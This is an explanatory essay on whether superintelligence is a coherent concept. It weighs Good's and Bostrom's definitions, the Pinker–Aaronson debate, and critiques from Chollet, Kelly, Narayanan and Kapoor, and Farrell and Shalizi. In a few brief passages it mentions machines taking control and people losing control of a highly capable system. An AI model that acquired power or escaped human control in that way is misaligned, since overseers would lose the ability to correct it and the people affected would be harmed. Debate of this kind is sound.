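# Is superintelligence a coherent concept, and how can claims about it be judged?

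## What "superintelligence" means and what would make it coherent

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, including physics, medicine and negotiation. People usually have an AI system in mind, though the definition does not require one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest idea, meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people can. No definition of AGI has won general agreement.

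Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, but people make confident claims about it, for instance that it will arrive within a few years or that no one could control it. Some writers reply that the concept makes no sense or describes something impossible, while others think the concept is clear enough and only the engineering is left. Much of this disagreement arises because people use the words "superintelligence" and "coherent" to mean different things.

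### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. By 1959 the statistician Irving John Good had described a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012) includes both in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject.

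Good's best-known statement came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. An online collection, organism.earth's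 *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, omits that condition.

The wording most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Good's definition says "all" intellectual activities, so a machine doesn't qualify if even one person stays ahead of it at one activity. Bostrom's "practically every" allows a few exceptions but leaves unclear how many. Bostrom also left open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, whereas Good was defining a machine.

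Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they can do things that no single person can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

"Smarter" is vague, so it helps to speak of capability instead, meaning what a system can do on a given task. Capability is different from power, the ability to change the world, which also depends on tools, access and institutions. A brilliant chemist in a locked room, for example, is highly capable but has very little power. Good and Bostrom were both defining a level of capability.

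### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, each much more capable in a different way. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster, so the outside world would seem slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general domains. Its builders could improve it by adding members or organising them better, and it would do best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage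 in practice. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals, since a dog given more time still could not learn algebra.

The collective form still excludes the companies that Bostrom had excluded in 1998, because the standard requires breadth as well as size, and existing organisations don't meet it. The guide's example is the American retail chain Target. If someone pockets a packet of chewing gum, an employee can step in as fast as any individual could, but the organisation adds no new thinking at that moment. Any cleverness it has went into the procedures, perhaps months earlier.

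Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the other two, so they differ in what they can do directly but hardly at all in what they could eventually achieve. They also differ in how they scale, which the guide illustrates with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

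Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number has a plain meaning if it refers to speed, but if it refers to quality, it adds nothing to "a great deal smarter" until someone supplies a scale, which formal measures of intelligence try to do.

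### Four meanings of "coherent"

The psychologist Steven Pinker says that superintelligence is not a coherent concept and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that it is, but they mean different things by "coherent". In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson explains that he means people could recognise superintelligence if they saw it. Pinker first meant that superintelligence could physically exist and then, when pressed, that the word refers to a single real phenomenon. Logicians use a fourth meaning, freedom from contradiction. Examples from the same exchange show how these four meanings differ.

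Take a square circle. Every point on a circle lies at the same distance from the centre, while the corner of a square lies about 1.41 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side does. No figure can satisfy both descriptions, and nobody needs to run an experiment to find that out. The phrase contradicts itself. (Aaronson mentions an escape route. Measure distance as a taxi does on a street grid, adding the east–west blocks to the north–south blocks, and the points at a fixed distance from the centre do form a square. But that gives "distance" a new meaning. It rescues the words and abandons the original idea.)

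A perpetual motion machine involves no such contradiction, and it shows that a thing can be recognisable but physically impossible. Anyone would recognise a sealed box that drove a wheel year after year with no fuel or outside supply of energy. The box is impossible because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law that people discovered by studying the world and could not have learned by studying the phrase "perpetual motion machine".

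Pinker suspects that superintelligence, like "superpower", is a list of separate abilities grouped together only because somebody imagined them in one person. His example is Superman, who flies, has enormous strength, sees through walls with X-ray vision and freezes things with his breath. Anybody who met Superman would recognize that he had superpowers. Machines can already fly and see X-rays, but each ability depends on its own technology, and no single physiology produces them all. An engineer who studied superpower in general would therefore learn nothing useful about aircraft.

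Suppose that someone before 1940 had described a single device that does difficult calculations, plays music, keeps a calendar and lets friends talk across the world. One mechanism lies behind the whole list, because a machine that follows stored instructions will do a new job when someone gives it new instructions. To someone who doesn't know of that mechanism, the list looks as arbitrary as Superman's. Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why such different abilities should ever come in one box, and the question sounds sensible. Yet the description would have been free of contradiction, recognisable, physically possible and about one real kind of thing before any such device existed.

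So the absence of superintelligence today does not make the concept incoherent in any of the four senses. But the example gives no reason to think that superintelligence will turn out to be like the computer rather than like Superman, since the two kinds of list can look exactly alike before anyone knows the mechanism.

One of the four senses is easily settled, because Bostrom's definition contains no evident contradiction. "More capable than the most capable person in nearly every field" is no more self-contradictory than "taller than the tallest person". The serious disagreement is over the other three senses.

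### True by definition and true of the world

Good's paper contains two kinds of claim that people often confuse. The first is that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human engineer at designing machines. This is true by definition if designing machines is an intellectual activity, because a machine that lost to human engineers would not count as ultraintelligent. No experiment could therefore refute the claim, and it gives no information about whether such a machine will ever exist.

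The other claim is Good's forecast that, more probably than not, somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This is an empirical claim, and the century ended without such a machine. That outcome counts against the forecast but does not quite refute it, because Good said only that the event was more probable than not. It has no bearing on the definition, which is not a prediction.

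Bostrom's 1998 paper also contains both a definition and a forecast. The definition takes up a couple of paragraphs, and most of the rest argues that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of this century. As part of that argument, Bostrom assumed the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, carrying some 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal, and multiplied these to get an upper estimate of roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 months, supercomputers would reach the brain estimate in about 2015, and if they doubled every 18 months, in about 2024. Any of those inputs could be wrong, and a critic can say which one and by how much, but a definition can't be tested this way.

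A change of definition can also make a false sentence true without any change in the machines. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers whatever the existing statute counts as AI. In the wording that Giella reproduces, that is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email spam filter seems to qualify. Superintelligence has therefore existed for decades under this definition, although no known system meets Bostrom's.

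The renaming has caused confusion. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to reserve the new term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". The federal definition may also change. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. So when someone announces that superintelligence is here, it helps to ask whose definition they are using before asking for evidence.

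### Where AI stands, and the question it leaves

As of December 2026, AI is above human experts in some fields and uneven in others. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang took this as a sign that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field. Even Wang, an optimist, listed "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as still missing. Most chatbots carry a warning that they make mistakes (Tom's Guide, *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*), and excellence in one field does not show equal judgement in the rest. Companies nevertheless say they are working towards superintelligence. In *The Future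 is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects people to be using it "in the next few years". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on such limits.

That last proposal, to limit how smart a system may become, requires a practical way to measure how smart it is. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ, for use alongside other tests. The claim that predicting text well tracks the quality Bostrom had in mind is empirical and needs to be tested.

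People in other fields often judge claims about things nobody has observed. Engineers can judge whether a bridge will stand before anyone has built it, because they have measured the strength of steel and know how loads add up. They reason from an anchor, something already known that supports a prediction about something unknown. Candidate anchors for superintelligence include definitions, imagined cases, the measured behaviour of present AI systems, trends in that behaviour, and the physical limits on any computer. Examining a definition can show that an idea contradicts itself, but not when superintelligence might arrive. A trend can be used to estimate a date if it continues, though a trend in test scores may have little to do with whether "intelligence" names one thing or many. The difficulty is to work out which anchors can support which claims.

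## The case that superintelligence names no single thing

Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this case in June 2022. People were then debating whether larger versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would one day do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker thought this was a bad question because it assumed that there is such a thing as general intelligence for larger versions to approach. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay, a reply, and Pinker's answer to the reply.

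### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker complains that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. In the mystical descriptions, a machine can solve any problem. Pinker instead defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means computing in ways consistent with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Attaining a goal usually means trading off several goals against one another.

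On this definition, nobody can call behaviour intelligent without knowing the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is clever under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. Goals are neither clever nor stupid, so they have to come from somewhere else. Engineers give them to machines, and natural selection gave people a jumble of them, including comfort, status, curiosity and the well-being of loved ones. No physical system can know every detail of the world it works in, either. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

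Pinker also doubts that anyone has a reason to build a machine that does everything. He argues that a mechanical engineer would not want to copy the fragile human body, and that a self-driving car does not need to be good at babysitting. In a later message to Aaronson, he gave the example of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people in the 1960s expected to own by now. It is physically possible, but it would be extremely difficult to build and of little benefit.

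The premises about goals and environments are difficult to dispute, and they rule out an all-purpose problem solver that needs no knowledge of its surroundings. But the conclusion goes further than they do. Basketball tactics are good or bad only relative to a goal and a set of rules, yet one coach can still be better than another at winning under professional rules, winning under college rules, and losing on purpose. Similarly, one system could beat another at nearly every goal anybody cares about, and Bostrom's definition requires only that. To rule out such a system, Pinker needs the further premise that the mechanisms behind different abilities have so little in common that nobody will get most of them into one system. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

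### Why Pinker accepts g but will not extrapolate it

This position looks odd at first because Pinker defends IQ testing. He accepts that what psychologists call g, the "general factor" in human intelligence, is real and useful for studying differences between people. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, asked why g, if it measures something real in people, should stop making sense just above the highest score anyone has achieved.

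The answer depends on where g comes from. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as repeating strings of digits. Statisticians can use these correlations to combine the results into a single score, g, that captures as much of the variation as possible. Suppose people take ten tests and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5. The best single score then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%, of the variation in standardised results. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10%. The calculation uses only the correlations, so the figure would be 55% whether they had one cause or many.

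Pinker compares g to the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives a car. Cars with powerful engines tend to have better suspension and sound systems too, perhaps because people who pay more get all three. The rating is useful to a buyer, but it does not explain how an engine works, and fitting a bigger engine will not improve the sound system. Pinker makes the same point with the pentathlon, where good swimmers are on average also better fencers and shooters, but nobody could design a "superathlete" by extending the overall score.

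The correlations already fail to hold in machines. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, Pinker says, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall digits far better than any person. François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives an earlier example in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In the 1960s, a programmer named Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that Evans had solved the puzzles himself and the program only recorded his solution. A test that measures something general in people may therefore tell us very little about a machine, because a programmer may have worked out the answers beforehand.

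The IQ scale also stops being meaningful at extreme values. By convention, 100 is the average and 15 points are one standard deviation, so an IQ of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the human average. No population contains such a person, so the number describes nothing. Pinker also likens g to horsepower, which is a meaningful variable but does not explain how cars move. That comparison partly supports the opposing view. Engineers can talk sensibly about an engine ten times as powerful as any yet built, because horsepower has a physical unit. g has no such unit, though a better measure might supply one.

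Pinker makes a similar point about mechanisms when he compares superintelligence with Superman's "superpower". Anabolic steroids make people faster and stronger, but nobody thinks that a large enough dose would let an athlete fly. Pinker suspects that people who expect superintelligence from ever larger models are making this mistake. Whether they are depends on what larger models turn out to do. But Pinker also says that g partly reflects the amount of neural tissue and how fast signals travel through it, and engineers can raise the equivalent quantities in a machine far above the human level. The correlations among people's abilities don't show whether abilities would rise together in such a machine.

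### Chollet on the range of human intelligence

Chollet accepts that human intelligence is broad and asks how broad it is. *On the Measure of Intelligence* compares intelligence to physical fitness. If researchers gave people physical tests such as sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, yielding a physical g factor. That would not mean a very fit person could handle any physical task. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they cannot function on Venus or almost anywhere else in the universe.

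Chollet thinks that human minds are general in the same limited way. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They pack shapes together well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. They can find close to the shortest route through a small number of dots on a page, apparently by eye. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that picks the farthest dot at each step. The two puzzles look similar, but only finding a short route resembles something that human ancestors needed to do.

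In a 2017 essay Chollet had gone further and denied that general intelligence exists at all, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips have eight possible outcomes. If these are equally likely and the first two flips are heads, the third is heads in one of the two remaining cases and tails in the other, so no prediction method can do better than guessing. The same is true for sequences of any length.

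Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds, unlike ours, in which the past tells you nothing about the future. After a thousand heads in a row, someone who thinks all sequences of flips are equally likely must still give even odds on the next flip, while everyone else will suspect that the coin has two heads.

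Yudkowsky then shows that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns. The narrowest method in his example always gives a 73% chance of heads, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession updates its estimate after each flip. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2), so four heads and no tails leave a one-in-six chance of tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but it ignores the order of the flips. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every flip. The person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than the person.

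This seems a good answer to the theorem, and Chollet notes in his 2019 paper that the problems that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible ones. The more modest claim that intelligence always has a scope still stands. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. So "universal intelligence" is a bad goal for AI research. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does have a scope, since "practically every field" means every field of interest to people. Chollet grants that engineers might build systems that learn more efficiently than people do, or over a wider range of tasks, and that such systems would have intelligence beyond the human kind.

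Chollet doubts that machines can be much more intelligent than people. In March 2026 he wrote that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, since a nearly spherical ball cannot get much rounder. He agreed that machines have other advantages, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* reports and disputes Chollet's further claim that people can get most of these advantages from external tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may never notice a pattern that involves all 500.

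Part of this dispute is only about the word "intelligence". Chollet does not count speed and memory as intelligence, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a system performs, whatever the source of that performance. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it were fast enough and could hold enough in memory.

### Kelly on the ladder of intelligence

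Kelly (2017), a technology writer, goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel, which no one knows how to do. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human can match, but it is less intelligent in other respects. Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence is left over from an old picture of evolution, in which fish rose to become reptiles and then mammals, with humans at the top. Biologists gave up that picture because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

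The animals show that some minds cannot be ranked. They do not show that no two minds can be. Imagine scoring three minds out of ten for memory, reasoning and social skill. If one scores 9, 9 and 9 and another scores 5, 6 and 4, the first is ahead on every count, and nobody needs to decide how much memory is worth in units of social skill. If the third scores 9, 9 and 3, its comparison with the second does depend on the weights. Bostrom's definition describes a mind that is well ahead almost everywhere, which is the easy case. (It still needs a measure within each field, and a list of fields that nobody has rigged.)

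Kelly argues that the easy case will never arise. Engineers always face trade-offs, he says, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a machine built for the purpose. This is often true of machines of similar cost. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it still calculates faster than any person and stores more telephone numbers than anyone can remember. To be a superintelligence, a general AI would have to outperform people, and it could do that even if it did worse than a specialised AI in every field.

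Kelly's essay therefore contains both a claim about meaning and a prediction, that "no one entity will do all we do better". The two are hard to reconcile, because a sentence has to mean something before anyone can predict that it will stay false.

### What has changed since 2022

To support his argument, Pinker wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He reasoned that people use language mainly to express their intentions and work out those of others, and that GPT-3 had no way to represent an intention. He was wrong about whether people would use such models for this work. Google and Microsoft have since built AI drafting into Gmail and Outlook, and lawyers took up the technology within a year. But he was right about the risk of fakery. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers over a filing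 that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

In July 2022 Pinker also told Aaronson that AI better than people at driving appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson replied that the best prototypes already seemed close to human safety, at least for a taxi service in a city that its operator had mapped in detail. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities, and its service developed roughly as Aaronson described. "Decades" was too pessimistic for those cities, but the service does not yet show that AI can drive anywhere a person can.

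The argument from goals and environments doesn't depend on these examples, but they do bear on the further premise that different abilities need different mechanisms. The evidence for that premise is mixed. One kind of neural network, trained first to predict text, now drafts letters, writes software and proves theorems, though in 2022 it was natural to expect a separate system for each. Companies also have a good reason to build general systems, since they can train one model and sell it for thousands of jobs. Driving fits Pinker's view better, because Waymo spent many years on engineering aimed specifically at driving.

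Kelly's essay has a similar problem. In 2017, Kelly found no evidence that any measure of AI performance was doubling at regular intervals, but researchers have since found several that are, including the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. This is evidence about the pace of progress, but it doesn't settle whether the tasks all depend on a single ability.

### From intelligence to power

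Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a different argument that doesn't depend on predicting what AI will be unable to do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung lets a programmer get a new task done with less effort. But they argue that what matters for the world is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence.

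People today have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. This definition, unlike Bostrom's, is based on power. They argue that AI is another tool that will raise human ability, so the right comparison is between AI and people who are using AI. In that comparison, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent.

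Narayanan and Kapoor also separate two steps that stories about superintelligence tend to combine. First a highly capable system acquires a great deal of power, then people lose control of it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring the power. Many obstacles to acquiring it already exist, because they lie outside the AI. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. A program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers couldn't let them learn from millions of crashes.

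In September 2025 the two wrote, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Their original essay suggests that they consider it incoherent if it means a point far along a single scale from mice through humans to machines, because no such scale exists. They seem to consider it impossible, or at least implausible, if it means an AI that far outperforms even people equipped with AI, or one that gains unlimited power by improving its own design.

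Neither verdict applies directly to Bostrom's definition. It needs no single scale, as the comparison of the three minds showed, and it compares the machine with people who don't have an equally good machine to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this comparison is unhelpful, since people will have the machine. But their own comparison has a drawback. If there is time, a person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone by accepting whatever it suggests, so the AI can never beat the pair, however capable it becomes. In chess, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a human working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, which means the pair plays superbly while the human contributes nothing.

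The argument therefore depends on how much the person adds, and in how many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor expect chess to be a rare case, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that nothing about evolution on the savanna would have brought human forecasting to its highest possible level. They replied that their claim was about trained teams with data and software, not people relying on evolved ability alone. That reply is fair, but it makes the disagreement one that forecasting contests can settle, rather than one about whether the concept makes sense.

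### AI as a social technology

Some sceptics go further and say that AI is the wrong sort of thing to compare with a person. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They describe the models as a new way for people to use information that others have gathered, and so group them with writing, print and libraries. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), which compares AI with markets and bureaucracies.

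Their central term is "coarse-graining", a simplified summary that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. Market prices and census categories are examples. A buyer can learn from the price of copper that it has become scarce without learning what went wrong at the mine. On this view, a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Someone gains or suffers from the choice of what to discard. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain dealers sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the wheat.

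Farrell and Shalizi call AGI "a loose notion in urgent search of an empirical approximation" and argue that debating it distracts from what AI is doing to institutions now. Farrell had earlier explained in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* how this focus on institutions adds to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that AI may bring sweeping social changes but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those changes will be.

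This is a persuasive account of where language models come from, but a weaker argument against superintelligence, because a machine's origin does not determine what it can do. A model may be a summary of human writing and still produce something that no human wrote. Farrell and Shalizi warn that statistical models trained to do well on average do worse in rare cases, and may do badly with anything truly new. Language models have already contributed to new results in mathematics, so novelty alone does not make them fail. But mathematics may be a favourable case, because anyone with the training can check a proof, while a clerk's mistaken ruling on an unusual benefits claim may go unnoticed for years.

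Farrell and Shalizi have a stronger point about problems that have no best answer. During the Depression, an American agency, the Work Projects Administration, had to choose between stimulating the whole economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. No calculation can determine how much of one goal is worth how much of the other, so a cleverer official could not have worked out the right balance. Many government decisions are like this, and it is unclear what "much more capable than the best humans" would mean for them. A more capable planner might still find a scheme that did better on both goals than any the agency had considered, and might foresee side effects that everyone else missed. But once nobody can improve on one goal without giving up some of the other, the planner has to decide whose needs come first, and Bostrom's definition does not specify what it would mean to decide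 that more capably than a voter does.

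## The case that superintelligence is coherent though none exists

Scott Aaronson admitted in June 2022 that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence. He thought he could answer Pinker with an example instead, just as one could answer someone who doubts that there are prime numbers above 100 by pointing to 101. He described one thing an AI could do that almost anybody would call superintelligent.

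### The sped-up Einstein

Aaronson considers an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. He expects that, given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are roughly Einstein's own divided by a thousand. Einstein discovered special relativity a year later, in 1905, and a thousandth of a year is just under nine hours. General relativity took him another ten years, and a thousandth of that is less than four days.

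Aaronson then gives this Einstein some company: the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker himself, all running at the same speed and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks such a group would soon do most of the important thinking on earth, leaving people to understand its results and carry them out. As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

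1. A computer can in principle simulate a human brain well enough to say whatever that person would say.
2. A computer can run the simulation a thousand times faster than the brain.
3. Many such simulations can run at once and work together.
4. The result would plainly count as a superintelligence.
5. So superintelligence is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question.

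Aaronson doesn't expect engineers to build AI by simulating a person. He chose the example to avoid assuming anything that might turn out to be impossible. We know Einstein's level of talent is possible because he existed, but the simulation, the speed and the teamwork are assumptions.

### Objections to simulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers had already defended the first premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain, like every other organ, seems to be a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that a sufficiently detailed simulation can reproduce the behaviour of any such system.

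The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people can do more than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that if the brain uses such processes, engineers could build an artificial device that uses them too, though it might not be an ordinary computer.

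John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect simulation of Einstein might behave like Einstein and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems reasonable here, since physicists could use a correct theory of gravity whether or not its author understood it. The remaining objection is that human behaviour depends partly on something non-physical that engineers cannot copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not entirely rule it out.

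The second premise gets much less attention. Aaronson says only that if a simulated Einstein is possible, a faster one is too. On Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain, running the simulation a thousand times faster would take 10²⁰ operations a second, and more if it has to follow neurons in finer detail. The parts of the computer would also have to exchange signals a thousand times as often. No known law of physics forbids this, but the possibility of a simulated Einstein does not establish that hardware this fast is possible.

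### Einstein was not brilliant at everything

Pinker mostly attacked the fourth premise, that the result would plainly be superintelligent. He pointed out that Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and that in the early 1950s he thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would give the same advice sooner, and a faster Bertrand Russell would sooner propose, as the real one did, that the United States threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to world government.

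This objection succeeds against the example of a sped-up Einstein working alone. Bostrom's definition requires a mind to be far ahead in practically every field, which a very fast physicist with ordinary political judgement is not. Aaronson later called the example "unfortunate" for suggesting that he believed in lone geniuses, and he relied instead on the whole community of sped-up thinkers, which can include the best person in each field. But speeding that community up a thousandfold does not give it a way to decide whose advice to follow when its Einstein and its Russell disagree about the Soviet Union.

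### Does speed help with an exponential search?

Pinker also argued that a constant speed-up would barely extend the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates. If a searcher could check every theory up to 100 symbols long in a lifetime, a searcher a thousand times faster would get to about 110, since a thousand is about 2¹⁰. Pinker said the search has to focus on the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, which depends on the quality of the intelligence.

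Aaronson replied that the thought experiment already assumes Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, because the simulation is of Einstein and is only then sped up. Einstein did not find relativity by checking every theory of a given length. Whatever method he used would take the faster simulation a thousandth of the time, however many possible theories there are.

This answer is good for the discoveries Einstein made but weaker for any he didn't make. He died in 1955, so his whole career after 1904 would take the simulation less than three weeks, and he spent much of the second half on a unified field theory that never worked. Nobody knows what he would have done with the remaining 949 years. Aaronson conceded that a thousand years might not produce much more than the historical Einstein did, but he called this a radical position that nobody should take as the default.

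The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who took part in the same debate, did not think it so radical. He imagined speeding up a scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. The result would probably be thousands of mediocre papers. A sped-up Jane Austen might write *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but Davis thought great novels come from a lifetime of experience, so her next one would not necessarily be as good as *Emma*, let alone *War and Peace*.

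Aaronson answered with another supposition, that the simulated Austen did write a thousand more novels and that literary scholars who didn't know their origin judged them as good as the real ones or better. The scholars would surely be impressed, which helps to show that people could recognise such an achievement. But Davis doubted that more speed would produce the novels, and Aaronson assumed that they had been written.

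Davis also remarked, rightly, that nothing interesting would follow if all of human history ran a thousand times faster, since everyone would keep pace with everyone else. But in Aaronson's example most people stay at normal speed. Even if human scientists would eventually have made all the same discoveries, the simulated scientists could make centuries' worth of them before anyone else had finished a degree, at least where they did not have to wait for experiments.

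Pinker's remaining objection was that current AI isn't heading in this direction, since nobody is reconstructing Einstein's brain and language models don't think as Einstein did. Aaronson had already agreed with the first part. The objection doesn't refute any of Aaronson's premises, because they concern what is possible, not what any company is doing. It would matter a good deal if someone used the example of a sped-up Einstein to predict what the next language model will be like.

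### "Recognisable" and "physically realizable"

When the debate resumed in July 2022, Pinker said that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it. He now called it incoherent in the sense of not being "physically realizable". Aaronson considered this a big change, because he had thought Pinker denied that anyone could recognise it. Aaronson said that if the dispute was about physics, Pinker needed a reason to think that human brains, which evolved under tight constraints, were anywhere near the physical limit.

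Aaronson also described a more ambitious target, a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. This would be a quality superintelligence. The sped-up Einstein is not evidence that one can exist, because a thousand years of Einstein's thinking would give us more of his thoughts, not the thoughts of a better mind.

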